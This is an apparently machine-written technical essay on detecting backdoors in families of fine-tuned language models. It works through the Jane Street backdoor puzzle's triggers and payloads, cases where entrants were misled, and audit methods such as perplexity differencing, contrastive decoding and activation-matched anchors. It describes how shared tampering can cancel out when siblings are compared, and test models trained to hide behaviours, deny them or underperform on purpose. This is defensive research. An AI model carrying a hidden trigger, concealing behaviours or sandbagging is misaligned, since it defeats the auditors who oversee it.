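variance of the average = (nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

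The average of *m* independent measurements would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 models and a correlation of 0.3, this is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 20 / 6.7, or about 3.

| Models | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
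| Limit, 1/ρ | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Adding siblings can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ. The reason is clearer if the variance of the average is written as

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The second term shrinks as *n* grows because individual differences average out. The first doesn't depend on *n*, because it comes from what the models have in common. The same limit applies when an auditor averages similar fine-tunes to estimate the base.

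The limit can be very low when all the measurements come from one model. For the most correlated model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), asking for 20 ratings instead of 10 raised the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123. A more varied panel has a higher effective number. Hossain and colleagues' six frontier models had an effective number of 1.88, and adding five weaker open models raised it to 3.83.

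The formula describes only the precision of an average. Hossain and colleagues caution that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The formula also uses one average correlation for the whole group, which can hide a few models that always fail together.

Correlated benign variation helps when the auditor subtracts one sibling from another, because the variation they share cancels. If each model has benign variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.3, this is 30% smaller than for unrelated models, so tampering in one of them stands out a little more. This advantage depends on all the pairs being about equally correlated. If 12 of 20 clean siblings were trained on one dataset and eight on another, the eight could look like outliers.

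### Checking for a shared cause

Provenance records and statistical lineage tests can both expose a false claim of independence. Provenance records list the base model, data, teachers and software that a supplier used. Lineage tests, such as Zhu and colleagues' matching test, use the weights to assess whether two models have a common origin. If two suppliers say they worked separately but a test finds that one supplier's model descends from the other's, the auditor should not treat the two models as separate evidence.

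Lineage tests can't show that sibling models are free of a shared cause, because siblings have one by definition. A working test will find that every pair is related, whether the base is clean or has a backdoor.

The weights may also show no sign of a common teacher. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studies chains of ten generations in which every model is a fresh copy of the same base, trained on number sequences from the previous model. Each model's weights therefore descend directly from the base, so a lineage test would identify the base correctly but probably miss the chain of teachers.

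An honest supplier's provenance record could name the teacher. But a supplier who tampered with a model on purpose can leave out the incriminating step, and an honest one may not know that 250 documents in a huge dataset are poisoned. Records are therefore more useful for finding a possible common cause, such as a dataset that two models both list, than for ruling one out, since models that list different datasets may still have learned from the same web pages.

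A complete and accurate record of where the models came from does not prove that their origin is clean. A digital signature can establish that all the siblings came from a particular file and that nobody has changed the file since its publisher signed it. But the signature would be just as valid if the file already had a backdoor when the publisher signed it.

Records can still help the auditor decide how much weight to give each model. Suppose 12 of 20 siblings used the same dataset, five others had the same teacher, and the remaining three share only the base with the rest. The auditor can count the 12 as one group, the five as another, and each of the remaining three as its own group, then give each of the five groups one vote. A backdoor from the dataset would then control one vote out of five instead of 12 out of 20. Grouping doesn't help against a backdoor in the base, which would be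 in all five groups.

An auditor can look for tampering that sibling models share by examining what each model has memorised. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their 12 Phi models only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collected 510 outputs from each by varying the text-generation settings. The models often reproduced examples from their fine-tuning data, and the trigger appeared in every example that they reproduced closely and most often.

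This method examines one model at a time, so it doesn't depend on differences between the siblings. An auditor could also compare the results across models. If the same odd phrase turned up in several supposedly unrelated models, that would suggest a common source. The phrase might be harmless, such as a standard instruction in a popular dataset, so the auditor would still have to test whether it changes the models' behaviour. The method also relies on the models memorising poisoned examples, so it would probably miss a backdoor that an attacker inserted by editing the weights directly.

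## Uniqueness: what the 2026 Jane Street puzzle showed

Even if suppliers tamper with their models independently, an auditor still has to decide what a change found in only one sibling means. Methods that compare models usually rely on a uniqueness assumption: each alteration occurs in only one model, and anything that occurs in only one model is an alteration. If the first part is false, comparing the models can hide an alteration that several of them share. If the second is false, the auditor will mistake harmless quirks for tampering.

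Jane Street's backdoor puzzle is a useful test of both halves, because entrants published the behaviour they suspected and the organisers later released some of the answers. Entrants had to find both the payload and the triggers, whereas contestants in the SaTML competition already knew the payload and had to find only the triggers.

### The puzzle and its official answers

In February 2026, Jane Street released three backdoored models with 671 billion parameters each, all fine-tuned from the Chinese open model DeepSeek-V3. Entrants could download the weights or use an online service that returned replies and activations. Each model took up more than 600 gigabytes, so few people could run one themselves. Jane Street also released a warm-up model with about 7 billion parameters.

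Jane Street announced the results on 12 May. The table is based on two entrants' summaries of the announcement. One is in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, and the other is in a correction to his original entry that Kruger (2026) added in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*.

| Model | Trigger | Payload | Entrants who solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | The golden ratio, spelled out in English | About 15 of roughly 100 |
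| Model 1 | A Game of Life board drawn with "O" and "." | The next state of the board | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

Jane Street appears not to have published the answers for models 2 and 3 since then.

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant, who may or may not have been one of the three official solvers, discovered that model 1 played the Game of Life. This is a mathematical game on a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The entrant subtracted DeepSeek-V3's weights from model 1's, decomposed the difference and ranked tokens by how well they matched the main direction. Tokens containing "O" or ".O" ranked high in layers 3, 4 and 5. The entrant gave these tokens, and the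 results of some prompts built from them, to Google's Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life.

When the entrant sent a three-by-three board, model 1 listed each cell, counted its live neighbours and printed the correct next board. Model 2 replied that the same board looked like a diamond. The trigger was narrow, since model 1 no longer computed the next board if the entrant wrote "Solve this:" above the board or drew it with "X" in place of "O". This backdoor fits the uniqueness assumption well, although the entrant couldn't test model 3, which was offline.

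### Edits that overlapped

The three models differed less in their weight changes than in their behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* compares all three with DeepSeek-V3 and reports that the organisers edited only three kinds of attention matrix, the same three in every model, and that the edits were highly correlated. In all three models, the token that best matched the first-layer edit was the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

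*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* differs on the last point, reporting that the marker was prominent in models 2 and 3 but not in model 1. The two analyses may have scored tokens differently, but they agree on which matrices the organisers edited.

Correlated edits partly cancel when an auditor subtracts one sibling from another. Suppose the edits to three models are equally long and every pair has a cosine similarity of ρ. The squared length of each leave-one-out residual, relative to that of an edit, is then

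1.5 × (1 − ρ)

The residual is about 1.22 times as long as an edit if the edits are unrelated, but only 0.55 times as long if ρ is 0.8.

Whether this matters depends on what the edits have in common. Part of the overlap may come from fine-tuning the same base model with the same procedure. A high correlation doesn't show that the organisers planted a common backdoor, since even Khilar's unrelated clean fine-tunes had strongly correlated token rankings. If the overlap is harmless, removing it helps the auditor. But if every backdoor relied on it, for example to recognise where the assistant's turn begins, the residuals would contain only part of each backdoor. The evidence so far isn't enough to tell which is true, especially for models 2 and 3.

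Even with overlapping edits, an auditor could have compared the siblings to find which matrices to examine, because an unedited matrix is identical in all three models. Kruger counted 485 edited arrays of weights out of 90,427 in model 2, or about half a per cent. Comparing siblings reveals the edited arrays without the base model, unless the organisers made exactly the same edit in every sibling.

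The location of an edit in one model may not be a good guide to where another model from the same supplier was edited. In *Warmup task*, fremko compared the warm-up model with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that the organisers had changed only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Fremko assumed that the large models would be similar, but in those the organisers had edited the attention matrices and left the feed-forward layers unchanged.

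### Which model looked like the outlier

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* also measured how similarly the three models processed 55 ordinary prompts. The table shows some of the results as CKA scores, where 1 means that two sets of activations have the same geometry.

| Activations compared | Models 1 and 2 | Models 1 and 3 | Models 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, query matrix | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
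| Layer 20, query matrix | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Layer 40, query matrix | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Layer 40, output matrix | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Layer 59, query matrix | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

All three models had backdoors, but an auditor who assumed that most were clean would probably have flagged model 3 and cleared the other two. Models 1 and 2 could agree closely on ordinary prompts because those prompts didn't trigger either backdoor.

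The choice of measurement also matters. When the same author compared the lengths of the activations instead of their geometry, models 2 and 3 were the more similar pair. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that model 2 had the smallest weight changes, roughly half the size of model 1's and a third of model 3's.

### A signal in all three models that was not a backdoor

Kruger's original entry, from March 2026, seemed to provide much stronger evidence that the models shared an alteration. He asked each model to say "I hate you" exactly 100 times. All three refused. He then added what he believed to be each model's trigger:

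- "Current date: October 2025" for model 1
- "You are Edward Earth." for model 2
- "You are The Dormant One." for model 3

All three models now complied. Kruger called this a universal flag and argued that finding it in every model confirmed that the organisers had designed it as a signal. The phrase was a plausible choice, since researchers had often used it as the payload in experiments with backdoored models.

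After the results came out, Kruger wrote that he had been wrong about all three models. He now attributed the flag to role-play, in which a heavily instruction-tuned model goes along with whatever identity or situation the prompt suggests. On this account, the behaviour came from the base model and was unrelated to the backdoors. The flag is therefore not evidence of a shared alteration, and an auditor can go wrong by treating a behaviour as more suspicious because every sibling has it.

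Comparing the models with one another could not have exposed this mistake, because they all behaved the same way. The obvious check was to try the same prompts on the unmodified DeepSeek-V3. Kruger had done this for a different behaviour, writing code that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, and discounted that behaviour for model 1 because the base model also wrote such code. He reported no similar check for the flag, and in his correction he recommends rigorous controls of this kind.

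### Distinctive behaviour that was not a backdoor

The puzzle is better evidence against the second half of the assumption. Several entrants found that model 3 tended to switch to German. The two-person team saw this when they generated text by repeatedly choosing tokens that a backdoored model favoured more than the base did. Model 3 produced German, model 1 Hebrew and model 2 Korean. In another test, model 3 wrote a German passage about Siemens telegraph equipment and then repeated one sentence 73 times.

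German was therefore distinctive of model 3, and an auditor comparing the sibling models would have had good reason to investigate it. Jane Street, however, listed it among the false positives. It may have been a side effect of the fine-tuning, but nobody seems to have established the cause.

The team's candidate payload for model 1 is an even clearer example because the team tested whether it was unique. They exaggerated selected weight changes in each model and looked for words that the model then repeated. The results suggested "ODE" for model 1, "Secret" for model 2 and "REF" for model 3. They then ran an automated search, much like TML's in the SaTML competition, for strings that would make each model, without the exaggeration, produce its word.

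As a check, the team swapped the words between models, for example by searching for a string that would make model 1 repeat "Secret". These searches did much worse than the original ones, and the team could not find reliable triggers on the unmodified DeepSeek-V3 either. They concluded that each payload was specific to its model. However, model 1's official payload was the next state of a Game of Life board rather than a repeated word.

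The swap test could show only that model 1 was easier to push towards "ODE" than its siblings, not that anyone had planted that behaviour. The team had chosen "ODE" because it stood out when they exaggerated model 1's changes, so it was likely to be easier to produce in model 1 than in the others. They wrote up their work without the official answers and were less confident about models 1 and 2 than about model 3. It remains unknown whether "REF" is related to model 3's backdoor.

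Distinctive patterns in the weights also misled entrants. In the late layers of model 1, the team found tokens related to clean energy, such as "Renewable", which have no obvious connection to the Game of Life. In model 2's weights, the team found mathematical terms, while Kruger, who analyzed a different matrix, found names such as "Edward" and "Earth". The team's matrix reads directly from the model's running activations, which makes it easier to match with tokens. Kruger's works on a compressed version of those activations, so his matches may have been less meaningful. He tried 84 combinations of the names and settled on "Edward Earth", which was wrong.

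Petrowitsch and colleagues showed in a controlled experiment that a harmless fine-tune can leave the same distinctive trace as a backdoor. For each of their backdoored models, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranks tokens by how strongly fine-tuning taught the model to respond to them. It ranked the trigger first or second in several backdoored models, but just as high in the controls. The method detected that the models had learned to respond to the trigger, but did not reveal whether the trigger led to bad behaviour.

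Among sibling models, this could easily happen by accident. If one supplier's training data contains an unusual product code, that supplier's model may be the only one that responds strongly to it.

Khilar dealt with a similar problem by also training decoys, phrases that share some of a trigger's wording but leave the model's answers honest. Khilar counted naming a decoy as a failure, so the method couldn't succeed just by noticing that some opening phrase was special. Its good results under this rule suggest that auditors can sometimes use the weights to tell a trigger from a harmless phrase, at least in small models.

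None of Jane Street's large models was clean, so the puzzle can't show how often a clean sibling would have looked more suspicious than a tampered one. ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* describes a contest with seven fine-tunes of one very small model, only one of which had an undeclared trigger. Several scanners ranked a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organiser reported this result, and the models were designed to be hard to tell apart, so it doesn't indicate how common the problem is.

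### Siblings as controls

Sibling models proved more useful for rejecting candidates than for confirming them. In *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, the entrant tushardahiya thought that model 2 might respond to requests disguised as calls to a software tool. When the disguised request was for a haiku about spring, rain, the ocean or the forest, the model wrapped its poem in the format of a tool's response. When the topic was autumn or Paris, it wrote an ordinary haiku. The pattern was repeatable, and the model's activations also differed between the spring and autumn prompts.

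Then tushardahiya sent the spring prompt to model 1, which also replied in the tool format. This one test was more informative than many variations on model 2 alone, and it was reason enough to drop the claim to have found model 2's trigger.

This reasoning depends on the first half of the uniqueness assumption. If the organisers had planted the same backdoor in both models, the test would have led tushardahiya to reject the right answer. Model 1's official trigger is quite different, which makes a shared backdoor unlikely, but only the answer for model 2 could rule it out.

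Testing a sibling can also show whether an effect is peculiar to one model, which varying the prompt can't. In model 1, tushardahiya found that certain opening instructions led to less secure password-checking code. "Current year: 2025." had this effect, but removing the colon or changing the year to 2026 prevented it. These controls showed that the effect depended on precise wording, but not that it was a backdoor, and it was not the official one. Trying the same instructions on models 2 and 3 would have shown whether they shared this sensitivity.

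| Candidate | Where entrants found it | What it turned out to be |
|---|---|---|
| Playing the Game of Life | Model 1, but not model 2 | Model 1's backdoor |
| Repeating "ODE" | Model 1, with much weaker results on its siblings | Not the official payload |
| German text | Model 3 | A false positive, according to Jane Street |
| Replies in a tool format | Models 1 and 2 | Not model 1's backdoor, and unconfirmed for model 2 |
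| "I hate you" on request | All three models | Role-play, according to Kruger |

Only one of the three candidates that seemed specific to one model was a backdoor, and neither of the two that appeared in several models is known to have been one. Five candidates are too few to estimate error rates, and entrants were more likely to publish striking behaviour. Still, these cases illustrate why finding a behaviour in only one model is much weaker evidence for a backdoor than finding it in several is against one, provided the auditor has reason to believe the backdoors differ.

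Kruger missed a chance to use siblings in this way. His analysis of model 1's weights turned up many tokens containing "." and "O", but he dismissed them as common tokens that would appear anyway and pursued "October" instead. The Game of Life board consists entirely of those two characters. If the tokens had appeared only because they were common, they should have ranked about as high in models 2 and 3. He could have compared the three lists to check whether they were specific to model 1.

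An auditor can also create a sibling with a known backdoor to learn what a method can detect. Fremko measured how differently the warm-up model and its base processed each token in the vocabulary, and found no clear outliers. To interpret this, fremko fine-tuned another copy of the base with three triggers. Two were single emoji, and both ranked among the top 0.3% of tokens. The third was a nonsense phrase of 11 tokens, whose average score of 0.91 was barely above the median of 0.87. Fremko concluded that the warm-up model's trigger must be longer than one token. The official trigger, 15 digits of pi, was consistent with this.

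### How much the entrants relied on the base model

The puzzle only partly tests comparison between sibling models, because entrants could identify the base model. Jane Street didn't name DeepSeek-V3, but the models' configuration matched it, and anyone could download the original weights, so entrants had a trusted reference to subtract. They also knew that every model had a backdoor, which an auditor normally wouldn't know.

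The successful weight analyses used the base model as a reference. According to Kruger's correction, Jane Street confirmed that one of the three winning approaches to model 1 was to decompose its weight difference from the base and match the resulting directions to tokens. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes the same approach and uses model 2 only to check the result.

Entrants also used the base to solve the warm-up. They exaggerated the fine-tuning by computing

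W(α) = B + α × (W − B)

where B is the base and W is the released model. Setting α to 1 gives the released model, and larger values exaggerate its changes. At about 2, the model began calling itself Claude. Between about 3 and 5, it recited the golden ratio without any trigger. The Claude identity was another misleading lead. Even without exaggeration, the warm-up model answered "Hello Claude" by saying that it was Claude, while its base said that it was Qwen, so this behaviour passed a comparison with the base. It was not the official backdoor.

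Kruger later wrote that exaggerating model 1's changes would have unambiguously revealed the Game of Life. The two-person team's results cast doubt on this. They exaggerated the changes in all three large models and got text in several languages, followed by the mistaken payload "ODE".

An auditor without the base model could instead add a multiple of model 1's leave-one-out residual to that model's weights. This would exaggerate what is distinctive about model 1 but also push it away from the changes in models 2 and 3, which could itself cause odd behaviour. None of the entrants' accounts describes trying this.

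*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* suggests that the base may not have been strictly necessary for finding the tokens, because they might also show up, with more noise, in a decomposition of model 1's full weights. This might not work reliably, since without the base, Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor gave very uneven results on the SaTML models.

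## Borrowing a reference from outside the family

Entrants in the Jane Street puzzle could subtract the original DeepSeek-V3. An auditor who lacks the base model, or doesn't trust it, can still compare the siblings with a public model from another family, such as Llama for a group of Qwen fine-tunes. Siblings are easy to compare with each other because their weights line up, but any tampering they all share cancels out. A model that another company trained from scratch is much less likely to contain the same tampering, but it also differs from the siblings in many ways unrelated to tampering. Its weights don't line up with theirs, so the auditor has to compare outputs or find a way to translate between the two models' activations.

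### A precedent from compilers

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a program that a computer can run. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a malicious compiler that adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program. It also adds its malicious code to every new copy of itself. The compiler's source code looks clean, and recompiling it with the same compiler doesn't remove the attack.

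Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes how to detect this with a second compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Check whether the result is identical, bit for bit, to the suspect compiler.

The program from step 1 may differ from the suspect compiler in machine code, but it should behave as the compiler's source code specifies. Its output in step 2 should therefore match what the suspect would produce from the same source if it had not been tampered with. An exact match shows that the suspect corresponds to its source code.

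Wheeler points out that the second compiler may even be malicious, as long as this doesn't affect the result of the check. For example, a compiler that tampers only with banking software would still work. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), gives a formal proof and demonstrates the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

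The same principle helps an auditor choose an outside model, which only needs to be free of whatever the siblings share. With compilers, which can produce identical results every time, any mismatch needs an explanation. That test doesn't work here because models from two families never match exactly.

### Ranking what the suspect writes

Perplexity differencing, a method from 2026, avoids having to match weights by comparing the probabilities that two models assign to the same text. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives each token. The auditor takes about 10,000 three-token openings from general text, such as web pages, and has the suspect continue each one for up to 100 tokens. The auditor then calculates each completion's perplexity under both the suspect and the reference, and reads those with the largest differences.

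Suppose the suspect gives the tokens of a completion an average probability of 0.5, so its perplexity is 2. If the completion is ordinary text, the reference might give its tokens an average of 0.25, for a perplexity of 4 and a difference of 2. If the completion contains a planted false claim, the reference might give its tokens an average of 0.02, for a perplexity of 50 and a difference of 48. The planted claim would rank far above the ordinary text.

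The developers tested this on 76 models with planted behaviours, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. For the vast majority, the highest-ranked completions showed what fine-tuning had taught the model. Backdoored models often produced the payload without the trigger, so an auditor could learn the payload without knowing the trigger. If the payload was a fixed sentence, it typically ranked first.

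The model from before fine-tuning was the best reference, but models from unrelated families revealed the behaviours nearly as often. This is probably because well-trained models assign roughly similar probabilities to ordinary text, so text that is likely only under the suspect model still stands out.

A test on a public benchmark supports this. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and has learned not to admit it. An AI agent investigates each model and makes ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if any guess is right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time by conversation alone, and 58.0% with the best tool tested.

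Giving an agent the completions with the largest perplexity differences raised this to 73%. The agent beat all the earlier tools whether the reference was the true base or OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which comes from another family. The improvements were on largely the same behaviours with both references.

These results may overstate how well the method would work on real tampering. It works because the test models' hidden behaviour shows up in unrelated text, and an attacker could train a backdoor that affects the output only when triggered. The method also failed on several test models. In one that deliberately underperformed on tests, it found only a decoy habit of using double negatives.

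The auditor must also trust that the reference assigns a low probability to the planted text. In the example above, a sibling with the same false claim might also give the claim's tokens a probability of 0.5, and the difference would be zero.

### Contrastive decoding with and without the base

Perplexity differencing ranks text after the suspect has written it. Contrastive decoding changes how the text is generated. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, choose each token using a score that favours whatever fine-tuning made more likely:

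score = (1 + β) × log p_fine-tuned − β × log p_base

Here *p* is a model's probability for the token, and β sets how strongly to exaggerate the difference. With β at its usual setting of 1, a token's new probability is proportional to the square of its fine-tuned probability, divided by its base probability. An ordinary word with a probability of 0.5 in both models gets a weight of 0.5. A planted word with a probability of 0.2 in the fine-tuned model and 0.01 in the base gets a weight of 4, so it becomes eight times as likely as the ordinary word. To avoid nonsense, the method excludes tokens with less than a tenth of the fine-tuned model's highest probability.

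Brzozowski and colleagues tested 20 models, created by teaching each of four base models five different sets of false facts, one set per model. They gave the models almost nothing to continue, such as "The" or "In", and graded how many exact facts a second AI could recover from the generated text. The average grade was at least 4 out of 5 for 16 of the 20 models. Qwen3-32B averaged 3.49 with the base model and 1.82 without it. The base model mattered less for the much smaller Gemma-3-1B, which averaged 4.31 with it and 3.71 without it.

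Another reference can replace the base model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two methods on AuditBench. The first keeps only the strongest component of the singular value decomposition of each weight difference, so it needs the base model. In early results, it revealed the hidden behaviour in 85% to 98% of attempts on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but in only 18% to 38% on models trained on example conversations. The second method, a form of contrastive decoding, performs about as well and also works without the base model, using what the paper calls a "safety-prompted reference".

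That is good evidence that an auditor can do without the base model, but weaker evidence for using a model from another family, because a reference with a safety prompt can come from the same family. Contrastive decoding is also harder across families because it combines two probabilities for the same token, so models with different vocabularies need some form of translation. Perplexity differencing avoids this by scoring whole completions, although differences in how the models split text can still affect the scores.

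### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

An outside model becomes easier to compare if the auditor first trains away its innocent differences. Haselhorst and colleagues do this with activation-matched fine-tuning, the method that exposed the altered refusals in two of the SaTML models. They run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and train a clean public model, called the anchor, to minimise

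‖h_anchor(x) − h_suspect(x)‖², added up over the layers

where h(x) is the list of activations that prompt *x* produces in a layer. The prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor. How much the two models still differ on a new prompt is that prompt's score.

In one test, the suspect model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning Harry Potter did not activate the backdoor, but a group of prompts about the books still scored about six standard deviations above the average group. An auditor who knew nothing about the trigger could therefore have come close to identifying it.

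Haselhorst and colleagues also replaced the true base with Llama 3.1 8B for two other backdoors, one that produced sexist replies to racist prompts and one that produced romantic replies to emotionally vulnerable users. The first two rows for each backdoor show how many standard deviations the prompts scored above harmless ones. The third shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the ten highest-ranked of 518 prompt groups matched the backdoor. A random order scores about 0.02.

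| Backdoor | Measure | True base as anchor | Llama as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist replies | Prompts with the trigger | 9.2 | 3.4 |
| | Similar prompts without it | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| | Quality of the top ten | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Romantic replies | Prompts with the trigger | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| | Similar prompts without it | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| | Quality of the top ten | 0.62 | 0.10 |

The Llama anchor still separated triggered prompts from harmless ones, but an auditor doesn't normally have triggered prompts. The auditor would read the top ten groups, which became much less informative. Part of the loss may come from a change in method. The two families' activations have different lengths, so the researchers added a layer to translate between them and matched the models at one depth instead of throughout.

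The method needs an anchor without the hidden behaviour and training prompts that don't activate it. If the anchor already has the same backdoor, it may imitate the suspect even on triggered prompts. Some group always ranks first, so the auditor also has to recognise meaningless results. In a control with a clean fine-tune, the four highest-ranked groups had no common theme, and three of them scored much lower when the anchor was retrained on different prompts. This retraining is a useful check before treating a group as suspicious.

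### Cross-examining two providers

*Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gets the second model by giving the same training task to two independent providers. Like RTTD, it compares untrusted models, but it needs only two, and they can have different architectures.

The client searches for a small patch that, when added to images, pushes a model towards one output and makes the two models' activations as different as possible. The search can also find such a patch in a clean model with an ordinary weakness, so the client trains each model a little further on a tenth of the clean data and tests the patch again. If the patch's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, the client concludes that the model has a backdoor, because training on clean data tends to weaken backdoors.

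The detection rate was 97.5% to 100% for ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with false positive rates of 0% to 5%. For LLaVA, which answers questions about images, the detection rate was 90% to 95%, with false positive rates of 0% to 10%. In a separate test across six architectures, leaving out the extra training raised false positive rates from zero to between 10% and 30%.

This setting has no trusted base, so there is no result with one to compare against. The client has to trust its own clean data, and Wang and colleagues assume that the providers don't know how the client will check the models. If both providers planted the same backdoor, the models might react to the trigger in the same way, and comparing their activations would help much less. The extra training could still expose both models, but only if the search had found a working patch.

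The results also provide little evidence about auditing ordinary language models. The patches were for images. For models that generate text, the search formula includes the attacker's intended output, which an auditor wouldn't normally know.

### What an outsider adds to the siblings

Comparing a model with one from outside its family can expose something the family shares, as a comparison of Chinese and American models illustrates. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) train a small network to describe two models' activations using one dictionary of features, or recurring patterns. The dictionary has a section for features found in both models and a separate section for each model's own features.

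Comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B revealed a feature in Qwen that controls censorship and statements favourable to the Chinese government. Suppressing it led Qwen to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Comparing DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B revealed a similar feature in the DeepSeek model. DeepSeek built that model from a Qwen3 model, so comparing the two Chinese models with each other might well have missed what they had in common.

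The drawback is that an outside model differs from the audited models in many other ways. According to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), one comparison can produce thousands of features, and only a small fraction may matter. The method also doesn't determine whether a developer introduced a feature deliberately. Some of the differences come from the outside model. Llama, for instance, had a feature for claims of American superiority, which would be a false lead for someone auditing Qwen.

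| Where a behaviour occurs | Siblings compared with one another | Siblings compared with an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| One sibling | That sibling differs | That sibling differs |
| Every sibling, through tampering | No difference | All the siblings differ |
| Every sibling, as an innocent habit | No difference | All the siblings differ |
| The outsider only | No difference | All the siblings differ |
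| Every sibling and the outsider | No difference | No difference |

An auditor with one outside model can't tell the three middle rows apart. A second outside model from another family can help rule out a peculiarity of the first, but can't distinguish tampering from an innocent habit. The auditor has to examine the behaviour itself to do that.

An auditor who adds outsiders also has to decide how many of them must differ from the siblings before investigating a behaviour. Suppose one of three outsiders shares the siblings' backdoor. If the auditor investigates only behaviours that all three lack, they will miss the backdoor. Requiring only two of the three to lack a behaviour would catch it, while still filtering out the quirks of a single outsider.

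Models from outside the family may share more with it than an auditor expects, since even models from different companies make correlated errors. Brzozowski and colleagues found an example in their models trained on false facts. A fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez kept appearing in the output, whether the facts were about baking, drug approval or Roman concrete, because the Claude model that wrote the training documents had reused her. Comparing the sibling models with each other could have missed her because she was in all of them, but subtracting the base model revealed her.

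An outside model might also have revealed the invented expert, unless it had learned from similar text. Such experts now appear as authors on 1,655 records in the research archive Zenodo, so future models from several companies could learn the same names.

An auditor can combine the two kinds of comparison by collecting completions from all the siblings and scoring each text under every sibling and the outsider. If a text stands out for only one sibling, the auditor can use leave-one-out residuals to look for the responsible weights in that model. Text that stands out for all the siblings could come from a shared backdoor.

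Subtracting the other siblings' average score removes the family's harmless habits, but the auditor has to keep the original scores as well, because only they can reveal a backdoor that all the siblings share. The outsider's perplexity is part of every score, so the subtraction cancels it, just as subtracting one sibling from another cancels the base model.
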